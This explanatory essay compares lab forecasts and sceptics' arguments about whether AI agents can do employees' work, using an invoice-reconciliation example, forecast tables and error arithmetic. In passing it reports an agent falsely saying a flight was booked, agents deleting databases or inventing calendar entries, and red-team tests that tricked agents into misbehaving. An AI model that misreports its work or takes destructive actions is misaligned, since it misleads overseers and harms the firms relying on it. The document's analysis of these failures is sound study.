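# How close AI agents are to doing the work of human employees: laboratory forecasts, sceptics and the evidence

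## What is in dispute, and what "as good as an employee" can mean

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set up to carry out work in many steps. Software runs the model in a loop and gives it tools such as a browser, files and other programs. Since late 2024 the heads of the companies that develop these models have predicted that agents would soon do the work of human employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, call the products a failure.

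The two sides are often arguing about different things. Altman also predicted that agents would "materially change the output of companies", which could happen if staff just worked faster with AI. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport interprets Altman's prediction as a larger claim, that managers would assign projects to agents as they do to staff, and says this did not happen. Marcus sets a still higher standard, that agents should eventually do any cognitive task one might ask a human to do. A person could accept the claim about company output and reject the other two without contradiction.

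### One office request, step by step

The meaning of "agent" is also unclear. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that at a conference held by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, every talk used the word dozens of times before one speaker finally defined agents as "models using tools in a loop". In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents, in which the model chooses each next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance. The office automation of the 2010s was more rigid than either. *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that it could copy entries from one database to another but could not deal with exceptions.

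A task is one piece of work with a result. In an ordinary example, the finance manager of a mid-sized firm types a request to reconcile March's supplier invoices with the firm's records and list any that need a query before payment. Reconciling means comparing entries in separate sources and settling the differences. A clerk checks each invoice against the purchase order, and often against the record that the goods arrived. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which describes an AI system for this kind of work, mentions complications such as suppliers that appear under several versions of their name, payments split across periods, and gaps between invoice and payment dates.

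In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the loop inside his company's coding agent. The invoice request would go through the same loop. Software first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, the permissions that apply and the manager's request. The model then outputs either a reply to the manager or a request for a tool call. For the invoices, it would first request a tool call, say to list the files in the March folder. The software executes the call, adds the result (forty file names) to the prompt and runs the model again. The next call might extract the supplier, number, date and amount from each PDF. Later calls might query the accounting system and then run a short program that pairs invoices with entries.

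The pairing program in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) allows amounts to differ by up to one cent and dates by up to seven days, and it accepts supplier names with a similarity score of at least 0.85. Failed steps go back into the loop, and the code for one group of invoices took four attempts to capture the invoice numbers. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

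The manager wants the deliverable, the finished file or product that a client or manager receives. Here it is a spreadsheet of matched invoices with a list of queries. The agent's closing message is not a reliable sign that the deliverable is complete or correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the database contains a reservation.

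The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. Anthropic treats the two terms as synonyms, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness broadly enough to cover both. The concept is needed to interpret test scores, because a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together.

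The harness also controls how much of the history the model receives. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process in one call, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. Whether a manager's remark on the second of the month still has any effect on the thirtieth therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

### Four standards for one spreadsheet

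Suppose the agent returns its spreadsheet with thirty-six invoices matched and four listed as queries. One of the matches is wrong. The supplier billed maintenance at the wrong service tier, and the total agrees with the ledger only because a colleague copied the ledger entry from the same invoice. One of the queries is needless, because the firm paid that bill in two instalments. The billing error is realistic. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a maintenance overcharge of $234.18 in an invoice for $47,832.15, and finding it required reading the contract.

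The spreadsheet passes as a useful first draft, because the clerk corrects two lines and still saves most of a morning. Researchers call this kind of gain uplift, meaning how much more or faster people work with AI than without it. The saving depends on how the clerk finds the two lines. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the example of a ledger of 10,000 records. At 99.9% accuracy, ten records are wrong, in no predictable place, and any of them could be critical. If the clerk has to recheck every line to find the errors, the AI saves little time.

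It fails as a deliverable that the manager accepts without repair, because the firm would pay the overcharge. The employee standard is work that an employer would take from a member of staff and use as it is. "Finance doesn't run on drafts; it runs on validated records," as Santiago Nestares puts it in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Nestares co-founded an accounting software company and so has something to sell, but the distinction between drafts and validated records is sound.

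A system can score highly on a test and still make mistakes that matter to an employer. Many tests report a rubric score, the share of listed quality criteria that a deliverable meets, sometimes with weights. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents for a client, includes an exercise in reviewing sixty invoices. The score gives a weight of 0.3 to correct decisions to flag or not to flag, 0.3 to the share of faulty invoices caught, 0.2 to naming the right type of fault, and 0.2 to giving a reason that a reviewer can act on. If ten of the invoices were faulty and a system caught eight, with no false alarms and with the right fault type and a usable reason each time, it would score 0.3 × 58/60 + 0.3 × 8/10 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.93, but the firm would still pay two faulty invoices.

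Doing the whole task unsupervised takes more than producing a correct spreadsheet. Someone else put the forty invoices in the folder, and if two more were in a colleague's inbox, the spreadsheet could be correct for those forty while March remained unreconciled. Consistency also matters, because nobody will check the result before the firm acts on it. One good demonstration shows that an agent can produce an acceptable reconciliation, but not how often it will. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row in about 42% of cases (0.75³).

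Failures also do more harm once the agent can act. In *Agents*, Willison (2025) cites the engineer Chip Huyen's useful distinction between tools that only read and tools that change something. A wrong line in a draft only needs an edit, but a wrong payment loses money and has to be sorted out with other people.

The fourth standard is a job held over months, where mistakes carry over. March's closing balance is April's opening balance, so an error missed in March is also in April's books. If the months were independent, an agent with a 95% chance of getting any one month right would get through a year without a bad month 54% of the time (0.95¹²). They are not independent, because one early error can spoil every month after it. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a test in this form, AccountingBench, built by Penrose Labs, in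 which models have to close the books of a real business using a year of its finances. A job also requires the agent to remember what the clerk explained in March. An agent that queries the same two-instalment bill again in April is repeating a task and falls some way short of holding a job.

None of this amounts to perfection, which human staff do not always achieve either. Many firms have one person prepare a reconciliation and another review it, so an agent expected to work unsupervised faces a harder test than a junior clerk usually does. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had the same difficulty comparing AI with people in an experiment he described in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. He could judge the plan, but he stopped the experiment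 before finding out whether the model could run the business. He wrote that he would also have some questions before trusting a human who promised the same.

### What a job contains besides tasks

A job is a changing set of tasks and continuing responsibility for them. For invoices alone, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, managing disputes, handling exceptions, detecting fraud, matching, finding tax codes and dealing with missing goods receipts. In a small firm, one clerk does all of that, answers the telephone and decides what can wait when busy. Mollick notes that in most jobs "using a computer" is one task among many.

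So agents could do every task in the catalogue well and the firm would still need someone to coordinate the tasks. But employers can also divide the work differently. A firm with three clerks might give most of the tasks to agents and the rest to one clerk, and the other two would lose their jobs even though the agents could not have done either job in full. Whether agents match an employee is therefore a separate question from whether they reduce the number of employees.

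Much of a good clerk's work is finding out what the manager left out of the request. *Generative AI in Accounting*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), notes that reconciliation usually needs input from other teams, such as whoever approves the invoices or deals with the supplier. AppSci-Bench tests this skill by leaving the rule for flagging an invoice unstated and omitting several types of fault from the examples, so the system has to get the rule from the client. The agent loop allows for questions. Bolin mentions that a run may end with a follow-up question for the user, and Schluntz and Zhang describe agents that pause for human judgement at checkpoints. It is harder for an agent to recognise that guessing would be a mistake and to know which question to ask.

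The employee also learns. After a conference of AI researchers in August 2025, Goldman warned that agents may not remember what came before. By November 2026, Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* described products that store past tasks and the whole company's context. Storage is only part of learning, though, because a note about the two-instalment bill helps in April only if the agent retrieves it and applies it to the right invoice.

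Some mistakes are easy to notice because something in the records contradicts them. Schluntz and Zhang think it crucial that an agent gets "ground truth" from its environment at each step, for instance from the result of a tool call. A column that does not add up provides this, but when the service tier is wrong, every figure still agrees, and only somebody who remembers the contract or thinks to open it will see the problem.

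Employees also act within limits on their authority, and a harness can enforce some of these limits on an agent. The prompt in Codex lists the folders that the agent may write to and explains when to ask for permission. Bolin notes that the sandbox, which limits what a command can touch, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Some of the limits on an employee are unwritten. The clerk asks before paying $20,000 to a supplier the firm has never used, even if her login lets her make the payment.

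### Which evidence bears on which standard

There are several kinds of evidence about AI agents, and people on both sides cite one kind as if it settled a question that requires another.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated forecasts | Did the laboratories and outside forecasters judge the pace correctly? | How good agents are now |
| Theoretical arguments | Is there a reason to expect language models to fail at long or unfamiliar work? | Whether a particular product does fail |
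| Time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability) | How fast is the manageable length of task growing? | Whether an employer would accept the result |
| Tests on commissioned work with a complete brief | Would a client take the deliverable as it stands? | Whether the agent could have worked without the brief |
| Tests with missing context, and trials against an employer's standard | Can a firm hand over a whole task? | Whether the quality lasts for months |
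| Laboratories' records of their own work | How much do agents do where access and expertise are greatest? | Whether other firms could get the same |
| Data from firms and labour markets | Have output, hiring or pay changed? | Whether the quality of agents is the cause |

Holding a job for months is the hardest of the four standards to test directly. A fair trial would last as long as a probationary period, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the end.

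## What the laboratories and outside forecasters predicted, and what happened

A forecast is good evidence if it has a deadline and an outcome that both sides would recognise. Few forecasts about AI agents have both, and most contain a hedge such as "may" or "could". If the event doesn't happen, how wrong the forecast was depends on the probability the hedge stood for. Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If "may" meant a 30% chance and nothing happened, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. If it meant 80%, the penalty is 0.64, about seven times as large. The heads of AI laboratories rarely give a number, so nobody can calculate their scores. The next best method is to check whether each claim, as originally worded, came true by its deadline, which is impossible for claims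 that fit any outcome.

The original wording matters because people drop hedges when they repeat a claim. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* begins with Altman predicting that agents would "completely upturn the workplace" within a year, then quotes his weaker written claim.

### The forecasts for 2025

Altman (2025) qualified his "join the workforce" prediction of 6 January, writing "we believe" and "we may see the first AI agents". A few agents at a few companies would have made it true, and because he wrote "may", it would not quite have been false even if there had been none. His other posts from that winter are more modest. In February he described a software agent that could "eventually" do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but he gave no year. He also expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent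 2024.

The survey figures in City AM fit the modest version. The consultancy McKinsey found that 62% of firms were experimenting with agents and nearly a quarter were scaling them, but no more than 10% were doing so in any single business function. Only 39% of firms reported measurable returns from AI, and most of those gains came to less than 5% of profits. At least one company reported a much larger effect. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that agents had let him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. But Benioff also sells agents, and the staff cuts may or may not have changed the company's output. Altman's claim therefore has some support if "companies" means a few of them, but it did not hold for companies in general.

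OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave examples that are easier to check. He said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI did release ChatGPT agent for such tasks, but Newport describes it spending fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. That performance would be unacceptable from an employee who books hotels, though one session doesn't show how often the agent fails.

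Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Financial Times in January 2025, with hardly any hedging, that 2025 would be the year AI "can do what, like, a PhD student or an early degree professional" can do (quoted by Marcus). He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with models "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and already beyond that in code.

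"Beginning to do" is a weaker claim than "can do", and Amodei also allowed himself "plus or minus a year or two", which makes a forecast for a single year hard to get wrong. He and Newport agree that coding is ahead. Newport calls the coding agents impressive but complains that nothing equivalent appeared for other kinds of work, while Amodei describes progress elsewhere as uneven. They disagree mainly about whether success in one occupation is enough to make the forecast right. Amodei's 2025 wording was about "a field", which could mean any field or every field. If it meant that AI would match a typical young professional, which is the natural reading, the forecast was right for programmers and too early for everybody else.

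### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

In March 2025 Amodei went further on programming. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported him predicting that AI would be writing all code a year later. That did not happen, though Anthropic, which has every reason to use its own product, came close. *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) at over 80% in May 2026, two months after the deadline. This figure measures only who wrote the code, and an engineer whose code Claude writes may still decide what to build and check whether it works.

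Anthropic's other 2025 warning came from its security department. Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer, told Axios in April 2025 that virtual employees would start to appear on corporate networks within a year. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) lists what would separate them from ordinary agents: their own "memories", their own roles in the company, and their own accounts and passwords. These are good criteria, because an observer could tick them off. Unfortunately the claim was that such employees would "begin" to appear, and one pilot project would satisfy that. Agent products with memory were on sale by November 2026, as the Kiplinger article described, but a product with a memory and a login is still some way from Clinton's picture. He worried about an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks before it did any damage. In June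 2026, after his deadline, Anthropic was still placing tasks that take a person weeks in the following year. (An agent's running time and a person's working time are different things, so the comparison is loose.)

OpenAI has the clearest successful forecast. The Information reported that in the autumn of 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. That month OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

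One reason to doubt the announcement is that OpenAI set the target, chose the measurements and judged the result. Another is its definition of "intern", which requires more than most interns could do, since few could match a skilled researcher's output over a few days, but omits a good intern's ability to notice when the assigned task is the wrong one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene. By the standards used for the invoices, such an agent delivers good work with a supervisor at hand.

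### Marcus under the same rule

Sceptics also make predictions for specific dates, and Marcus makes more of them than most. On 1 January 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped" and "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, including this one.

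He was right about most agents. But his wording, like Altman's, is vague, because he set no threshold for "reliable" and no boundary for "very narrow use cases". Coding agents were the success of 2025, and programming is a large profession. If programming counts as a very narrow use case, it is hard to think of a result that would have refuted him. If it does not, he was wrong about one of the occupations where agents mattered most, unless coding agents were also unreliable. He came close to saying this in the summer of 2025, when he cited complaints that they produced repetitive code that was hard to debug.

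Another prediction on the list was that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, and probably less than 5%. He was right by a wide margin. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed about 55,000 job cuts that year to AI, a small fraction of one per cent of American workers. The prediction was also easy, since neither Altman nor Amodei had forecast anything like 10% for that year.

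The score of sixteen out of seventeen needs some discounting for similar reasons. It leaves out the eight predictions in which he had medium or low confidence. Several of the seventeen predict that a known weakness will persist, and three of these (unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors) are so closely related that they would probably succeed or fail together. Still, predicting little change was a meaningful forecast when the heads of several companies were predicting the opposite. Elon Musk, for example, had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

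Marcus was wrong to predict in early 2025, in *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, that "all that we will have this year are demos". By August he acknowledged that all the big companies had introduced agents. The same post contains his boldest claim, that agents able to do what people ask of them will probably not arrive this decade outside narrow uses. He thinks agents will eventually do a huge fraction of all knowledge work, so he and Altman could disagree only about when that will happen, by ten years or more.

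### Forecasts still open

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the broadest forecast of 2026. In February he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

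O'Connor pointed out in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* that Suleyman might have meant either that AI would have taken over the work by then or only that it would be able to. Like Mollick, she noted that using a computer is only part of most such jobs, and she cited a study of Norwegian workers in which meetings took up 12% of working hours on average.

Suleyman has since moved towards the weaker meaning. In June he said on a podcast that he had meant tasks, not jobs, and that AI would let people get through their work faster. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treated this as a retreat. In October, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026), Suleyman shared an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will automate about 5% of work within ten years. Acemoglu reached this figure by estimating that fairly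 simple clerical and cognitive tasks that AI could take over make up about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that firms will automate about a quarter of that work within the decade.

Mynavi News points out that the two forecasts need not conflict, since Suleyman was talking about what AI could do and Acemoglu about what firms will adopt. That fits Suleyman's claim as he now explains it, but is hard to reconcile with "will be fully automated". Even on capability, Acemoglu's 20% is far below "most". The February wording is the better test of Suleyman's forecast, because the June version, that AI speeds up tasks, was already true for some workers when he made it. A Google study cited by Mynavi News gives the February forecast little support so far, since full automation accounted for less than 10% of tasks in general occupations.

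Anthropic's current forecast is more careful. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and that in 2027 AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". The trend is in time horizons, which a later section examines. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at 12-hour software tasks. If that length doubles every four months, it reaches 96 hours a year later, or more than two working weeks. With the older doubling time of seven months, it reaches about 39 hours, roughly one working week, in a year and two weeks in the autumn of 2027. The forecast could therefore hold even if the trend slowed considerably. However, "capable" is a weak standard here, because the 12-hour figure refers to tasks that the model completes about half the time, and an employer who waits two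 weeks for a result wants a higher success rate.

Anthropic has also made a more ambitious prediction. In *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, Willison quotes Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, on "powerful AI systems" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research examines what this would require and expects events to clearly disprove the prediction by mid-2027. It also notes that some of Anthropic's statements begin with "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, while others are weaker.

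OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says this system would also work under human supervision, so it could meet the target without being able to run a laboratory alone. It seems to differ from the intern in how much of the problem a person has to define beforehand, which outsiders will find hard to judge.

The table puts the claims together, with the hedges in italics.

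| Claim | Deadline | What would count | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman: we *may* see the *first* agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Managers at many firms assign whole projects to agents, and output changes | Missed on this reading; the literal wording cannot be scored |
| Weil: ChatGPT does things in the real world | End of 2025 | It finishes bookings and paperwork dependably | Product released, standard missed |
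| Amodei: AI can do the work of a PhD student or early professional | End of 2025 | Work at this level in most fields | Right for code, early for the rest |
| Amodei: AI writes all code | March 2026 | All new code, at least at the leading laboratories | Missed; over 80% at Anthropic in May |
| Clinton: virtual employees *begin* to appear | April 2026 | Agents with their own memory, role and accounts | Cannot be scored; "begin" has no threshold |
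| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, some of them several days long, under direction | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic: tasks that take days *could* come into range | End of 2026 | Success on such tasks at a stated rate | OpenAI claims this for some research tasks; no success rate in the forecast |
| Clark: systems that match Nobel Prize winners | Early 2027 | Original work at this level in many fields | Open |
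| Suleyman: AI fully automates most computer-based professional tasks | February to August 2027 | AI does most of these tasks without a person | Open; he has since narrowed it |
| Anthropic: tasks that take weeks *could* be possible | End of 2027 | Success on such tasks at a stated rate | Open |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Research under supervision, with less well-defined tasks | Open |
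| Marcus: agents far from reliable, *except possibly* in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | No dependable agent in any broad occupation | Right outside programming; the exception has no boundary |
| Marcus: AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | End of 2025 | Job losses due to AI | Right, and easy |
| Marcus: only demos this year | End of 2025 | No working products | Wrong |
| Marcus: no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Depends on the definition | Open |
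| Marcus: *probably* no broadly capable agents this decade | End of the decade | No dependable agents outside narrow uses | Open |

### Outside forecasters and the definition of the target

People who do not run AI companies give dates decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions, gave 2047.

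Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Together, the answers imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. This is rough, since medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly, but it shows that the panel does not consider AGI by 2050 more likely than not.

The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard that nine out of ten accountants would not meet in their own field. Employers require much less of a clerk, so the panel's 2050 date is not an estimate of when agents could hold an ordinary office job. The same experts could expect that to happen many years earlier without contradicting themselves.

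On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, changing only the wording of the question seems to move the predicted date by about four years. In July 2026 users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Roughly 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second, so a difference in crowd size can't explain the gap.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on the trend in time horizons rather than on a poll. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead, estimated that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, close to Anthropic's figure. A forecast based on this trend can change a good deal when a new model is measured. It also assumes that agents that succeed at long, well-specified tasks will succeed at work.

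Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from one word in its definition, so people who agree on what a system can do could still date AGI to different decades. Altman's essay of February 2025 defines AGI loosely as a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in *many* fields. OpenAI's older definition, which TIME quotes, requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at *most* economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers *every* non-physical occupation. A system that could replace a good programmer, analyst and translator but managed projects badly would arguably meet Altman's definition, might or might not meet OpenAI's, and would certainly fail the Institute's.

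Definitions are only part of the explanation, because some outside forecasters have also underestimated progress, particularly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to make the 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because the panel could be wrong about tests and right about how slowly success on tests spreads to whole occupations.

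Redwood Research may turn out to have been too cautious as well, despite its doubts about Anthropic. It expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a skilled person at an AI company a full working day. Anthropic's 12-hour figure suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 reached that point about a year early, although the test tasks differ from the company work Redwood Research had in mind.

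One forecaster corrected an earlier forecast in a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The post's new evidence is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon. The test set had nineteen software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved fourteen of them at least some of the time, far more than an "only demos" view would allow. It solved four reliably, and a manager could hand over only those four without planning to check the result.

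## Why sceptics think agents fall short, and the replies

Most sceptical arguments start from the gap between solving a task at least once and solving it reliably, but sceptics draw two different conclusions from it. Some think agents need more years of work on the present technology. Others think no amount of work on language models will produce an agent an employer can rely on. The failures customers saw in 2025 would have been much the same in either case, so the failures alone could not show which conclusion was right.

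### Errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result, it will succeed in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task (0.99¹⁰⁰). *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) quotes a more extreme example from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who is not a sceptic about AI. He described a model with a 1% error rate that plans "over 5,000 steps", and called the chance of a correct answer after that "random". Under the assumptions above, the chance after 5,000 steps is about 1.5 × 10⁻²² (0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰), much lower than "random" suggests.

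The research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 users of agents in March 2025, and nearly half cited reliability as a problem. The survey is small, though, and does not show that compounding errors were the cause.

The weakest premise is that one wrong step ruins the result. Agents see the outcome of each tool call and can try again, as the invoice system did when it needed four attempts to extract the invoice numbers. If an agent makes errors at a rate *e* per step and repairs a share *c* of them, its chance of success over *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, repairing nine in ten errors raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

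| Steps, at a 1% error rate | No repairs | 9 errors in 10 repaired | 99 errors in 100 repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

To succeed nine times in ten over Hassabis's 5,000 steps, the agent would have to repair about 998 errors in every 1,000.

So a lot depends on which errors an agent can catch. Programming errors are easier to catch because a broken program usually produces an error message or fails a test. The maintenance bill at the wrong service tier is harder to catch because all the figures agree. The agent also has to be able to undo the mistake, which is harder for a payment than for a draft.

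A check may also repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, complained in January 2026 that coding models make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). An agent that assumes the March folder is complete can check the forty invoices in it ten times and never find the two missing ones in a colleague's inbox. A second model that reviews the work helps only if it questions the assumption. But if errors cluster in a few attempts, more attempts will be free of errors than the formula predicts.

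Compounding also magnifies improvements. At a 1% error rate per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 0.1% the figure is about 693, so a seemingly small improvement lets the agent do work ten times as long. The argument gives the error rate that long work requires. It therefore supports the claim that agents can't do such work yet, but it doesn't show that language models can't reach that rate.

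### Imitation without understanding

Gary Marcus does think there is a barrier. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models imitate the words that people use when they carry out tasks.
2. Imitation sometimes produces the right action and sometimes does not, and a system that doesn't understand its actions can't tell which.
3. Real tasks take many steps, so sooner or later a bad step will do serious damage.
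4. Reliable agents therefore need a different architecture.

Marcus writes that current agents have no concept of what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry. He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI research, to be built around "world models". A world model represents the things a system deals with and how actions change them. A world model for invoices might contain suppliers, contracts and debts, and the rule that a debt paid in two instalments is no longer owed.

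Marcus's best evidence may be about security. He cites tests in which Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tried to trick agents into misbehaving. Even the most secure system failed 1.45% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 77% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9855¹⁰⁰). Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but few employers would let a stranger make 100 attempts to trick the same employee in an afternoon. Marcus blames the agents' failures on their superficial understanding of what people ask of them.

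The main reply is that Marcus's second premise doesn't establish how often agents will make mistakes. A system could lack understanding in his sense and still make fewer mistakes than a clerk, which an employer would probably accept. Some people who share his doubts about agents reject the premise itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, thinks models really are reasoning when they write out their reasoning, break a problem down and abandon an unproductive approach.

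Karpathy's view is somewhere in between. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that training on internet text gives a model both knowledge and general methods for solving problems. He thinks models rely too much on the knowledge and do badly when the work is unlike anything on the internet. This predicts many of the failures Marcus describes, but Karpathy treats it as a solvable research problem.

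Another reply is that agents already combine language models with symbolic software. When an agent writes a program to pair invoices with ledger entries, for example, ordinary software applies the rules exactly. Marcus wants much deeper integration than a language model that calls a spreadsheet, but the existing mix makes his prediction hard to test. If agents become reliable with the help of code, databases and automatic checks, his opponents will credit the language model and he will credit the other parts. He also cannot point to a rival product, so nobody has shown that his alternative would work at scale. He guesses that neurosymbolic AI receives about 1% of AI investment or less, which would explain why no such product exists.

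Marcus (2025) is more optimistic about the long run, when he expects companies to have "armies" of agents worth trillions of dollars. He later wrote that reliable agents may not require artificial general intelligence. But in August 2025 he "seriously" doubted that language models would ever provide the basis for them. By January 2026, according to Newport, he was saying that the technology would never deliver (the word "never" is Newport's paraphrase) and that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Marcus has not softened his view, and his forecast of no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027 is consistent with it.

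### No learning on the job

Patel's own objection comes from trying to use AI in his office. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that take in text and produce text, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rates the results five out of ten.

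Patel argues that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model's abilities are fixed when the customer gets it, so an agent could do many of the subtasks in a job passably and still not work as an employee. He kept paying a person to rewrite transcripts, even though Claude 4 Opus could technically do it, because the model couldn't learn his preferences.

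He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Karpathy made the same complaint in the October interview: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. Patel gave figures for the difference in a version of Meta's Llama 3. The model stores about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training, but holds about 320 kilobytes per token during a session, roughly 35 million times as much. A correction can therefore have a strong effect during a session but none afterwards. When Patel wrote essays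 with a model, its suggestions improved after he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained why, but it retained nothing about his taste in the next session.

There are three common replies: save notes, give the model a longer context, or train it further.

Notes already work to some extent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into summaries, as Codex does. But Patel found that Claude Code sometimes reversed an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work less well outside programming, where less of the work is text.

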